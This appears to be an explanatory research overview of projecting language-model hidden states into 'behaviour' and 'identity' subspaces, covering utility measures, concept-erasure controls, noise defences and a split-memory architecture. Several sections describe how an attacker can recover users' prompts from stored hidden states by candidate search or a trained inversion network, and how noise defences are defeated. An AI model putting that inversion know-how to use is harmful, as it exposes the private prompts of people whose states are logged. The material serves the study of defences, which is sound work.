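# Separating behaviour and identity in language model hidden states by subspace projection, and what it costs in utility

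## Hidden states, projections and the measures of damage

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises each list, and a final step converts the result into probabilities. The hidden state is the list of d numbers for one token position after a given layer. GPT-2 Small (2019) has d = 768, and Qwen3-14B (2025) has d = 5,120.

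Subspace projection is a way to test what the parts of a hidden state do. A researcher picks some directions in the d-dimensional space and splits the hidden state into the part that lies along them and the part perpendicular to them. The researcher then discards one part and runs the rest of the model's computation with the other. The loss in utility is the damage this does to the model's ordinary predictions. Much of the difficulty is in measuring that damage and checking whether the information the researcher meant to remove is gone.

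The terms "behaviour" and "identity" come from *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), which studies how much stored hidden states reveal about the prompts that produced them. Bell takes the k directions along which small changes to the hidden state most affect the model's loss. These directions span the behaviour subspace (P_B), and the remaining d − k directions span the identity subspace (P_I). The names are just labels, because the method ranks directions by sensitivity, and a direction can be sensitive without storing anything we would call behaviour.

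"Identity" has three unrelated meanings in this literature. Bell uses it to refer to which prompt produced a hidden state. Bell relies on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost never produce the same state, so the state in principle determines the prompt. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses "language identity" to mean which language a text is in, such as English or Chinese. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses the identity matrix, I, which leaves every vector unchanged, as a baseline and calls it "Identity".

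### Splitting a vector

Write the k chosen directions as the columns of a matrix U with d rows. The columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then Uᵀh is a list of k numbers, the coordinates of h along the chosen directions, and multiplying by U turns those coordinates back into a vector of d numbers. The two steps together make the orthogonal projector

P = UUᵀ

and its complement, I − P, gives whatever P leaves out. Keeping a subspace means replacing h with Ph. Deleting it means replacing h with (I − P)h.

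For example, in three dimensions, let the subspace be the line along the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let h = (3, 4, 12). The coordinate of h along u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the part of h inside the subspace is 5u = (3, 4, 0), and the part outside is (0, 0, 12). The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths, 25 and 144, add up to 169, the squared length of h. Applying P again leaves (3, 4, 0) unchanged.

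Some edits remove only a fraction of the part of h inside the subspace. Punglia and colleagues use the rule h′ = h − λPh, where λ sets the strength. Setting λ = 1 removes that part entirely, while λ = 0.5 turns the example into (1.5, 2, 12). Anyone who knows the rule can recover h exactly from this result by doubling the shrunken part. Partial deletion therefore destroys no information, although it may well change what the later layers compute.

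### Around zero or around the mean

The formulas so far measure everything from the origin, but hidden states need not cluster there. Suppose the average hidden state in the example is (0, 0, 10). Keeping only u then gives (3, 4, 0), whose third coordinate is far from the values that later layers normally receive. This removes both the 2 by which this state's third coordinate (12) exceeds the average and the much larger 10 that all states share.

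Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, avoid this by projecting around a mean μ, which they compute over a neutral collection of texts:

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Here h − μ = (3, 4, 2). Its part along u is (3, 4, 0), and adding the mean back gives (3, 4, 10) instead of (3, 4, 0). The edit removes only the third coordinate's deviation of 2 from the mean.

For deletion they replace UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ. In the example this yields (0, 0, 12), the same as the plain formula, because the mean has no component along u. In general, centring adds (I − P)μ to a kept state and Pμ to a state with the subspace deleted. When k is small, most of the mean usually lies outside the subspace, so centring matters far more for keeping than for deleting. Bell projects without centring, as do Punglia and colleagues. Part of any difference between their results and those of Kean and Boix-Adsera may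 therefore come from the mean alone.

### Reading the state out, or running the model on

There are two ways to get predictions from an edited hidden state. A direct readout skips the remaining layers. It applies the model's final normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and then the unembedding, the matrix that maps a hidden state to one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A full forward pass puts the edited state back into the model and runs the remaining layers.

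Bell shows that the two procedures can give opposite answers about which part of a hidden state matters more for prediction. The reason is partly arithmetic. In the example, (0, 0, 12) points in nearly the same direction as h, with a cosine of 12/13 or 0.92, whereas (3, 4, 0) has a cosine of 5/13 or 0.38. The same happens in high dimensions, because a random set of k directions holds on average a share k/d of a vector's squared length. With k = 128 and d = 768, the larger part has a cosine of about 0.91 with the original and the smaller part about 0.41. Normalization then scales the smaller part up to full size, and the unembedding produces confident predictions far from the clean ones. As long as k is much smaller than d, a direct readout will favour the larger part in any model, however well it is trained.

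The result of the full forward pass is not built in, because it depends on how the trained layers respond to a state unlike any they produce themselves. Bell uses the full forward pass for all the main results.

A more mundane mistake is to edit one vector and examine another. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that each block in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, returns its own output and the running total separately. The hidden state after the block is their sum. Code that stores only the running total is one block behind, and the software gives no warning, although the stored vector differs from the true one by 31% in the middle of the stack and by more than 90% at either end.

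### Perplexity, KL divergence and top-1 agreement

Let T be the number of positions, pₜ the unedited model's next-token distribution at position t, qₜ the edited model's, and yₜ the actual next token. Three measures of lost utility recur throughout this literature.

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ) )

KL divergence = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

top-1 agreement = the share of positions t at which pₜ and qₜ have the same most probable token

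Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the true tokens of a text, and lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every position, including the true one, has a perplexity of 20. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, so an edited model and an unedited one must be compared on the same text. For example, *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports a perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2 for a set of personal narratives and 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites of them. KL divergence and top-1 agreement compare the edited model's predictions with the unedited model's, so they don't require the true next token. KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

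The three can part company even at a single position with three possible tokens. Two invented edits show how.

| Clean probabilities | Edited probabilities | KL (nats) | Top token | Perplexity if the first token is true | Perplexity if the second token is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.38, 0.42, 0.20) | 0.036 | changes | 2.00 → 2.63 | 3.33 → 2.38 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.368 | stays | 1.11 → 2.00 | 20 → 4 |

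The first edit has a small KL divergence but changes the model's choice, while the second edit has ten times the KL divergence and does not. The first edit also improves perplexity if the second token happens to be the true one.

*When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) gives an identity that explains how perplexity can fall while KL divergence is positive. KL divergence is the average extra log loss of the edited model on tokens drawn from the clean model's distribution. In the first row, loss on the first token, which comes up half the time, rises by 0.274 nats, and loss on the second, which comes up 30% of the time, falls by 0.336 nats. The average is 0.137 − 0.101, or 0.036 nats. Real text does not follow the model's distribution exactly, so an edit can lower perplexity on a whole passage without making the model any closer to the clean one.

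Mirzanejad also proves that the top token cannot change if the KL divergence is below m²/2, where m is the gap between the two highest clean probabilities. In the first row, m = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.02, and the KL divergence of 0.036 is above it. The top token can stay the same even above the threshold, as it does in the second row, where the KL divergence is slightly higher than the threshold of 0.361.

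Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals and measured the flip rate, which is one minus top-1 agreement. Felicio then compared pairs of compressed models with different base models and test texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. In 11% of these pairs, the model that changed more decisions had the lower KL divergence. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions (0.12 in the first row of the table), misordered only 1% of them. KL misorders pairs mostly because a few tokens with very large divergences can dominate the mean KL while adding only a few flips.

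Felicio's disturbances included rounding, pruning, adding random noise to the weights and removing layers, but not projecting the hidden state. For a given model and text, flips grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, up to about 0.25 nats. Edits to the hidden state can produce a KL divergence of several nats, where no simple conversion between the two measures is safe.

Another measure is task accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Two models can have equal accuracy and get different questions right. An edit can also raise accuracy while moving the model far from its original predictions, so a good score does not establish that the edit caused little loss of utility.

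### Why distance is a poor substitute

Measuring how far an edit moves the hidden state would take less computation than measuring how it changes the predictions. In the three-dimensional example, deleting u moves h by 5 units and keeping only u moves it by 12. This distance is a useful measure of damage only if longer moves do more damage.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that distance between logits measures damage to the prediction well. In its example, a sentence describes pouring milk into something, and "cup" and "glass" are equally likely to come next. Raising one logit by a small ε and lowering the other by ε moves the logits by a squared distance of 2ε² and produces a KL divergence of about ε²/2 nats. Making the same change to two very improbable words moves the logits just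 as far but produces almost no KL divergence. The two measures differ because distance counts every token in the vocabulary equally, even though the prediction depends on only a few plausible candidates.

Xu tested this in ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters by editing the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These edits moved the logits less than random edits of equal length, but their KL divergence and effect on the loss were several times as large on average. The differences were uneven across documents. The KL divergence was larger than for random edits in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Xu's experiments also covered only the final hidden state, where no later layer can compensate for a change.

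For small edits to earlier layers, Bell approximates the expected KL divergence as about ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the change to the hidden state and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. If F is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a step of length 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.5 nats along the first and 0.005 along the second. Projecting out an entire subspace is generally not a small edit, so its effect has to be measured by running the model.

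A hidden state's nearest cluster can also be a poor guide to its content. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of assigning a language to a hidden state, by the nearest language cluster and by the words decoded from the state. A state may be nearest to one language's cluster without decoding into words from that language.

### What "removed" means

A researcher who deletes a subspace to remove a feature, such as the language of the text, needs to check whether the removal worked. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from hidden states. Punglia and colleagues distinguish two versions. A frozen probe is trained on unedited states and tested on edited ones, so its accuracy shows whether the old decision rule still works. A retrained probe is trained on edited states and tested on other edited states, so its accuracy shows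 whether any rule of the same simple kind works.

Frozen and retrained probes can give very different results. Punglia and colleagues deleted ten directions associated with language and tested whether probes could still tell eleven languages apart. In three of four models, the frozen probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% at the layers they singled out, but the retrained probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every setting they tried.

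Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a hidden state h stores a feature y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, y). This makes the frozen probe useless, but a retrained probe recovers y exactly from the second copy.

The same example shows that a third test, checking whether the model's output changes, can't establish whether the feature is gone. Task performance collapses if the later layers depend on the first copy and holds up if they depend on the second, but y is still present in both cases. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of such edits, makes a related distinction. Success with a probe is evidence about readout, and the claim that changing a feature will change the output is stronger.

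A retrained probe at chance level is the best evidence of the three, though it covers only the family of classifiers that the researcher tried. Most probes are linear and could miss a feature that is encoded nonlinearly. An output test becomes informative once the retrained probe has failed, because an unchanged output then suggests that the model does not need the linearly readable feature at that layer. A changed output could mean that the model used the feature, but it could also occur because deleting many directions does harm whatever they contain.

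### Random controls of the right size

To rule out that explanation, researchers repeat the edit with the same number of randomly chosen directions. The comparison means little if the numbers differ. Jiang trained small transformers to track how deeply brackets were nested, in layers only 128 numbers wide. Deleting 32 random directions reduced a model's accuracy above chance by about 4%, and deleting 100 reduced it by 59%. If removing 100 chosen directions ruins performance, the result therefore shows little until researchers subtract the damage caused by removing 100 random ones.

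In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased grammatical dependency labels (subject, object and so on) from BERT, an older model that predicts words. One method used 779 projections and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to under 9%, but 779 random projections cut it further, to under 5%, so the drop doesn't show that BERT relies on those labels. A second method needed to remove only 41 directions and cut accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random ones left it at 94%. The second result is better evidence that BERT relies on the labels, even though the drop is smaller, because removing random directions did not reproduce it.

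The right random control also depends on whether the edit keeps or deletes directions. The control for keeping k directions keeps k random ones, while the control for deleting k directions deletes k random ones and so keeps d − k. A random subspace of dimension k is therefore a fair control for keeping Bell's behaviour subspace, but not for keeping the identity subspace, which has d − k dimensions.

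Deleting the same number of directions can remove different amounts of the vector, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Xu therefore rescales each random change to the same length as the change under test, and Jiang adds a control using random directions that carry about as much variance as the probe's own. Punglia and colleagues also delete high-variance directions that they found without any language labels. Deleting these also broke the frozen probe in three of the four models, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 100% at the layers they compared. With only a random control, the damage would have looked specific to language.

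### Ways to choose the subspace

The methods in use differ mainly in what they take as a sign of importance.

Variance-based methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) select the directions along which hidden states vary most. These directions may carry little information about a given feature. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) finds that, in the middle layers of several model families, probes could barely identify a word's language from the high-variance part of the hidden states but could identify it almost perfectly from the rest.

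Class-mean methods average the hidden states for each label and use the differences between the averages. Probe-based methods use the directions that a trained classifier relies on. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) projects out these directions and trains a new classifier, repeating until new classifiers can no longer predict the label. LEACE achieves linear erasure with a closed-form formula, so it doesn't need to iterate.

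Direct optimisation adjusts U until it meets some target. Kean and Boix-Adsera minimise the KL divergence between the full model and a version that keeps only the subspace, on the prompts of one task. Huang and Hahn rotate the whole space and divide it so that, within each subspace, every state lies close to its nearest neighbour, using neither labels nor outputs.

Gradient-based methods, including Bell's, compute how small changes in the hidden state affect the loss over many prompts and take the k directions with the largest effect.

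## Hiding the prompt with noise, and a model built with two channels

Services that run language models can log hidden states, put them in a search index, or cache them to save computation. Anyone who obtains a stored state may be able to recover the prompt that produced it. Bell split hidden states into behaviour and identity subspaces while looking for a way to prevent this without ruining the model's predictions.

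### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in the standard kind of language model, which reads text from left to right, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. A map with this property is called injective. The proof has several conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
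- Every component of the model is real-analytic, which means very smooth. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but rounding does not.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, with the last position attending almost entirely to the first token at which they differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. Training preserves this result because a gradient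 step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

Someone can still create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not strictly invertible, because components such as normalization can map different vectors to the same result. They are injective only when the inputs are restricted to actual text.

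The theorem sets no minimum distance between states, so two states could in principle differ by an amount too small to matter. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models. They found no pair closer than their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. The theorem doesn't cover models whose weights are rounded to 4 or 8 bits, but they found no collisions in the five such models they tested. In the three they compared with full-precision versions, rounding also increased the smallest distance.

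They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's hidden states without error, in about 28 seconds per prompt on average. This required the states at every token position. The last state alone determines the prompt in principle, but they leave recovering the prompt efficiently from that state to future work. Recovery is guaranteed even if the states contain small errors, as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens would produce.

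Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data-protection rules should treat them like the text itself. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data, but that argument covers training data, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt. Technical protections for training data don't protect prompts either. Bell fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. A search could still match all 1,500 new prompts to their hidden states at each of the three privacy levels tested.

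### Why projecting does not hide the prompt

Either part of the hidden state still distinguishes prompts after the other is deleted. On GPT-2 Small with k = 128, the identity part retains 92% of the median margin, the distance to the nearest state produced by a different text. The behaviour part retains 39%, about what any 128 of the 768 directions would retain, since √(128/768) is 0.41. Bell found that this share followed √(k/d) closely across ten models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters. In the largest models, Bell's estimate of the behaviour subspace changes a great deal with the sample of prompts, but this matters little here because most choices of 128 directions would leave a similar margin.

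Shrinking the distances between states offers little protection when the edit is deterministic, because someone who has the model can apply the same projection to candidate prompts and look for an exact match. Rounding to 8 bits doesn't solve the problem, since both margins on GPT-2 Small stay within 0.1 of their 16-bit values. The stored state can hide the prompt only if it includes something an attacker can't reproduce, such as random noise.

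### The price of noise

The defence that Bell studies stores h + ξ instead of h, where ξ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. The matrix Σ sets how much noise each direction receives. Averaging the small-edit approximation ½ ξᵀFξ over draws of the noise, with F again the Fisher information matrix, gives

expected KL divergence ≈ ½ tr(FΣ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose there are two directions, with sensitivities of 100 and 1. Noise with variance 0.01 in both costs ½(100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01), or 0.505 nats. The same 0.505 nats would pay for noise with variance 1.01 in the insensitive direction alone, about a hundred times as much. This makes it tempting to put all the noise where the model's predictions barely react.

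The formula holds only for small noise. On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, Bell added equal noise in all directions, with standard deviation σ. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the median KL divergence from 0.004 to 0.099 nats, about the 25-fold rise that the formula predicts. Raising σ from 0.5 to 5 should have multiplied the divergence by 100, but the divergence reached only 3.8 nats.

To measure privacy, Bell simulated an attacker who has a noisy state and a bank of candidate prompts that includes the true one. The attacker ranks the candidates by how close their clean states are to the noisy one, and succeeds if the true prompt comes first. The simplest version uses ordinary distance, so a wrong candidate beats the true one only if the noise, measured along the line between their clean states, exceeds half the distance between them. The attack therefore keeps working until the noise approaches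 that threshold, while the model's predictions get worse as soon as noise is added. With equal noise in all directions on Mistral-7B, the attacker still identified 94% of prompts at σ = 1, when the KL divergence was already 7.1 nats. At σ = 2, the attacker identified only 19%, with a divergence of 8.0 nats.

### Noise confined to a few directions

Bell then looked for better noise shapes. The most ambitious uses a second matrix, S, which describes the directions in which different prompts' states differ. It puts noise in the directions v where vᵀSv is largest relative to vᵀFv, which hides large differences between prompts with little predicted loss of utility. In theory, putting all the noise in a single direction works best against an ordinary distance search, but Bell spread it over 128 directions. The table compares this shape with others on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, at nearly equal KL divergence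 and with a bank of 500 candidates.

| Where the noise goes | KL divergence (nats) | Prompts found by the ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally | 7.12 | 93.6% |
| Identity subspace only, equally | 7.11 | 94.8% |
| Identity subspace only, less in sensitive directions | 7.10 | 93.2% |
| 128 selected directions | 7.05 | 7.0% |

The selected directions cut the attacker's success by a factor of 13, but little utility remains at a divergence of 7 nats. On GPT-2 Small, whose sensitivity is spread over many more directions, none of the shapes had a clear advantage.

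The improvement vanished when Bell gave the attacker the covariance of the noise. A better search ranks each candidate c, with clean state h_c, by

(h̃ − h_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̃ − h_c)

where h̃ is the noisy state. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions with more noise. (When Σ has no inverse, Bell first adds a small constant to its diagonal.) With this search, the attacker found 100% of the prompts at every noise level.

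This kind of noise must fail because it leaves some directions unchanged. Let P₀ project onto those directions. Then P₀ξ = 0, so P₀h̃ = P₀h, and the attacker has an exact copy of that part of the state. If the candidates differ there, only the true one matches. In Mistral-7B, noise in 128 of 4,096 directions leaves 3,968 unchanged. Confining the noise to the identity subspace also fails, because the behaviour subspace then receives none.

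Adding noise of small variance η in the directions that otherwise have none doesn't fix the method. If two prompts differ by δ, the attacker's probability of confusing them falls roughly as exp(−‖P₀δ‖²/8η), which is negligible when η is small. To hide even the pairs that differ most in those directions, η has to approach the average noise level, which makes the noise nearly equal in all directions.

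Against the better-informed attacker, Bell's measure of how much a good noise shape could help is the separation score:

G_Mah = tr(F) tr(S) / [tr((F^½ S F^½)^½)]²

The score is the factor by which the best-shaped noise would reduce the average distinguishability of prompts, compared with equal noise in all directions at the same predicted KL divergence. In two dimensions, suppose the sensitivities are 100 and 1. If prompts differ mostly along the less sensitive direction, so that S has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, the score is 101 × 101 / (10 + 10)², or about 25.5. If S has 100 and 1 instead, the score is 1 and shaping the noise gains nothing.

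At the layer tested on Mistral-7B, G_Mah is 3.8, compared with 1,043 for an ordinary distance search. Even 3.8 may be optimistic. Bell tested the formula's best noise shape at a middle layer of each of five models, with σ = 5. The most successful search still found every prompt in Phi-2, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-14B, as it did with equal noise.

### The empty middle

The largest experiment tested 1,536 combinations of noise shape, noise level, model and layer, using 32 layers from five models and a bank of 50,000 candidates. Bell counted a setting as moderately useful if top-1 agreement with the clean model was at least 0.5, and as moderately private if the most successful search found at most half the prompts. No setting met both conditions, a gap Bell calls the empty middle. Lowering the required agreement to 0.2 still gave none. Lowering it to 0.1 gave three, all in the first two layers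 of GPT-2 Small at the highest noise level.

A theorem points in the same direction. Take any Gaussian noise that covers all directions and has a predicted cost of at most K nats. Then there is some difference Δ between states, with ΔᵀFΔ no greater than ρ², for which

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ ≥ ρ²d / (2K)

The left side measures how easily an attacker can detect the difference. The bound holds because, after rescaling directions by their sensitivity, the total noise variance is at most 2K, so at least one of the d directions has a variance of no more than 2K/d. For d = 4,096 and K = ρ = 1, the bound is 2,048, and an attacker choosing between two such states would almost never be wrong. But Δ can be any vector within the limit, and there may be no two real prompts whose states differ by it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible difference, but it can't by itself explain why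 all 1,536 settings failed on real prompts.

One noise shape did reliably defeat the searches. It gives coordinate i a variance proportional to 1/Fᵢᵢ, so each coordinate contributes equally to the predicted KL divergence. Every coordinate receives some noise, so the searches have no noise-free part to match. At σ = 5, no search found more than 0.1% of prompts at any of the 32 layers. With equal noise at the same σ, the best search found at least 99.4% at every layer tested in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-14B.

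The noise destroyed the models' predictions. The mean KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions was 8.7 to 9.2 nats on Mistral-7B and Phi-2, 15.0 to 15.8 on the two 14-billion-parameter models, and 9.5 to 13.6 on GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer. Assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a divergence of at most ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, so at some layers the noisy GPT-2 matched the clean model's predictions less closely than a uniform guess would.

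It is also unclear whether the sensitivity-scaled shape is better or just noisier, because the same σ does different amounts of damage with different shapes. In a separate test, Bell matched the shapes on predicted KL divergence, and equal noise in all directions then often left the fewest prompts exposed on Mistral-7B and the 14-billion-parameter models. Another comparison matched the shapes on a formal privacy budget. Equal noise won or tied in all five models at the strictest budget, and sensitivity-scaled noise won in all five at the loosest. The searches found at most 8.2% of prompts in any of these matched settings, but the KL divergence was around 8 to 15 nats.

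As an alternative to adding noise to the full state, Bell used one small network to compress GPT-2 Small's state to between 16 and 128 numbers and another network to expand the result for the remaining layers. Most settings also added noise to the compressed state. None of the 44 settings met both conditions. The best top-1 agreement was 41.5%, in a setting without noise where the search found every prompt. Much of the loss in agreement therefore came from the compression, and a larger network or longer training might reduce that loss.

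### Reconstructing whole prompts

A search can only find prompts that are already in its bank. To test a stronger attacker, Bell trained a 57-million-parameter network to write out the prompt from GPT-2 Small's layer-6 hidden states at 32 token positions. Bell trained the network separately against each type of noise and tested it on 500 new prompts.

| Stored states | Prompts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
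|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal noise in all directions, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Noise scaled to each coordinate's sensitivity, σ = 5 | 0% | 1.1% |

The 22.6% exact recovery rate in the middle row overstates how well the prompt is hidden. A reader could understand most of a prompt with 95% of its tokens correct. Exact recovery is low mainly because one wrong token in 32 counts as failure. If errors were independent, 95.3% accuracy per token would produce about 21% perfect prompts.

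Sensitivity-scaled noise blocked recovery, but it again reduced utility more than equal noise did. Equal noise at this layer and σ gave a mean KL divergence of 4.8 nats, about half the lowest that Bell measured for sensitivity-scaled noise on any layer of this model. Some of the 1.1% may also come from the network guessing common words. Bell did not test the network on blank or shuffled states, which would have shown how much it could guess without information about the prompt.

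A similar network given only the last token's state did far worse. It recovered no prompt exactly and got 7.8% of tokens right without noise. Noise confined to 128 directions, which had failed completely against the informed search, gave the most protection against this network. The network never recovered more than 1.7% of tokens, even when Bell trained it on that noise. A defence that holds up against one trained network may therefore still fail against a simple search.

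### A narrow trunk and a wide memory

If noise can't separate the prompt from the prediction in existing models, another option is to change the model. Bell first fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with four training objectives meant to make prompts harder to distinguish, but all four failed. In one case, every margin shrank by about the same factor, a change of scale that both later weights and an attacker can compensate for.

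The alternative was to train a new design from scratch, the split-memory transformer. It divides each hidden state into a narrow trunk u with r numbers and a wide memory branch v with m numbers. In the main version r = 128 and m = 640, for a total of 768. The two parts go from layer l to layer l + 1 by

uₗ₊₁ = uₗ + Blockᵘ(LN(uₗ + γWᵥᵤvₗ))

vₗ₊₁ = vₗ + Blockᵛ(LN(vₗ + Wᵤᵥuₗ))

LN is layer normalization, and each Block is an ordinary transformer block with attention and a feed-forward network. Both W matrices are learned and carry information between the parts. The trunk can write freely to the memory, but the memory reaches the trunk only through the factor γ, which starts at 0.01 and can change during training. After the last layer L, the model computes its scores for the next token from the trunk alone:

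logits = W_out LN(u_L)

This design makes the output insensitive to the memory. In a simplified version of the model, a change in v affects the output in proportion to γ, and the corresponding Fisher information is proportional to γ², which is 0.0001 when γ = 0.01. The memory can still hold plenty of information that distinguishes prompts, so a defender could in principle add a lot of noise there with little loss of utility.

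Bell trained several 12-layer models for 20,000 steps on Wikipedia text and calculated the separation score at layers 4, 6 and 8. Bell trained the main version with a small added penalty that discouraged the memory from affecting the output.

| Model | G_Mah at layers 4, 6 and 8 | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 1.08, 1.27, 1.32 | 4.23 | 69 |
| Split memory, r = 128 | 7.26, 9.94, 11.67 | 5.80 | 330 |
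| Split memory, r = 128, no penalty | 8.39, 11.92, 8.32 | 5.82 | 337 |
| Split memory, r = 64 | 32.69, 20.74, 31.96 | 6.08 | 437 |

The highest score Bell found in any pretrained model was 9.3, in Qwen3-14B. The split-memory models with r = 64 exceeded it at all three layers, but their perplexity was more than six times the ordinary model's. The penalty term made little difference, which suggests that the architecture is mostly responsible for the higher scores.

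Part of the gap in perplexity may come from a difference in model size. Bell describes the models as matched at about 90 million parameters, but in the figures for the later scaling experiment, the split-memory model has 89 million and the ordinary one has 124 million. One passage in the appendix also gives the ordinary model's loss as about 5.6 instead of 4.23, which would make the gap much smaller, but the results of the scaling experiment are consistent with the larger gap.

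Bell plots the split-memory model inside the region of moderate utility and privacy that none of the 1,536 settings reached. But top-1 agreement compares a model with its own noise-free predictions, so this result leaves out the design's higher loss. A high separation score by itself would be weak evidence of privacy, because the search found every prompt in Qwen3-14B at a layer that scored 8.3.

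The score also varies widely between training runs. Three runs of the r = 128 model that differed only in random seed had median scores of 9.9, 16.5 and 32.4, compared with 1.27 to 1.28 for the ordinary model. In all three, about 99.6% of the sensitivity lay in the 128 most sensitive directions, but the share of the differences between prompts that lay in those directions varied, at 8.2%, 5.2% and 2.5% respectively. When nearly all the sensitivity is in a few directions, the score is roughly one divided by this share. The best r = 128 run scored as high as the r = 64 model, so the comparison doesn't establish that a narrower trunk separates the two kinds of information better.

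The score also varied with training length, falling and then rising. In a single run at each length, it was 46.5 after 5,000 steps, 9.9 after 20,000 and 31.1 after 80,000. The loss after 80,000 steps was 4.20, about what the ordinary model reached with a quarter of the training.

Bell trained both designs at four sizes, widening the trunk from 64 to 512 numbers as the models grew. Apart from the seed test above, each score comes from one run.

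| Nominal size | Parameters, split / ordinary | G_Mah, split / ordinary | Extra loss (nats) | Perplexity relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 30M / 34M | 9.8 / 1.6 | 1.18 | 3.3 times |
| 90M | 89M / 124M | 9.9 / 1.3 | 1.57 | 4.8 times |
| 300M | 293M / 458M | 28.8 / 1.2 | 2.00 | 7.4 times |
| 1B | 956M / 1.65B | 23.4 / 1.3 | 2.15 | 8.6 times |

The split-memory design kept its advantage in separation, by a factor of 6 to 24, but it lost more utility relative to the ordinary models as size increased. All these models trained on the same 164 million tokens, whereas a model with a billion parameters would normally need about 20 billion. With enough data, the loss of utility might stop growing with size, or shrink. The ordinary models also had more parameters at every size, and the difference was greatest among the largest models, so some of the widening gap may come from parameter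 count rather than from splitting the memory.

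## Part of speech: erasing a grammatical label from one layer or from all

Bell ranks directions by how strongly they affect a model's predictions, whatever those directions contain. In concept erasure, the researcher instead names a concept, finds the directions that carry it, deletes them and measures the damage. Much of this work has used part of speech, the label that marks a word as a noun, verb, determiner and so on. Labelled text is plentiful, and it seems plausible that a model uses a word's category to predict the word.

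### Train a classifier, delete its directions, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. It needs a set of hidden states with labels and works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, which computes one score per label as Ch. The rows of the matrix C are the directions that it reads.
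2. Delete those directions. The projection P onto the rest of the space, the nullspace of C, makes CPh = 0 for every h, so the classifier has nothing left to read.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and delete its directions too. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

One round of training a classifier and deleting the directions it uses is rarely enough, because several directions can each encode part of the label. Each new classifier uses directions perpendicular to those already deleted, so all the rounds together are equivalent to a single orthogonal projection.

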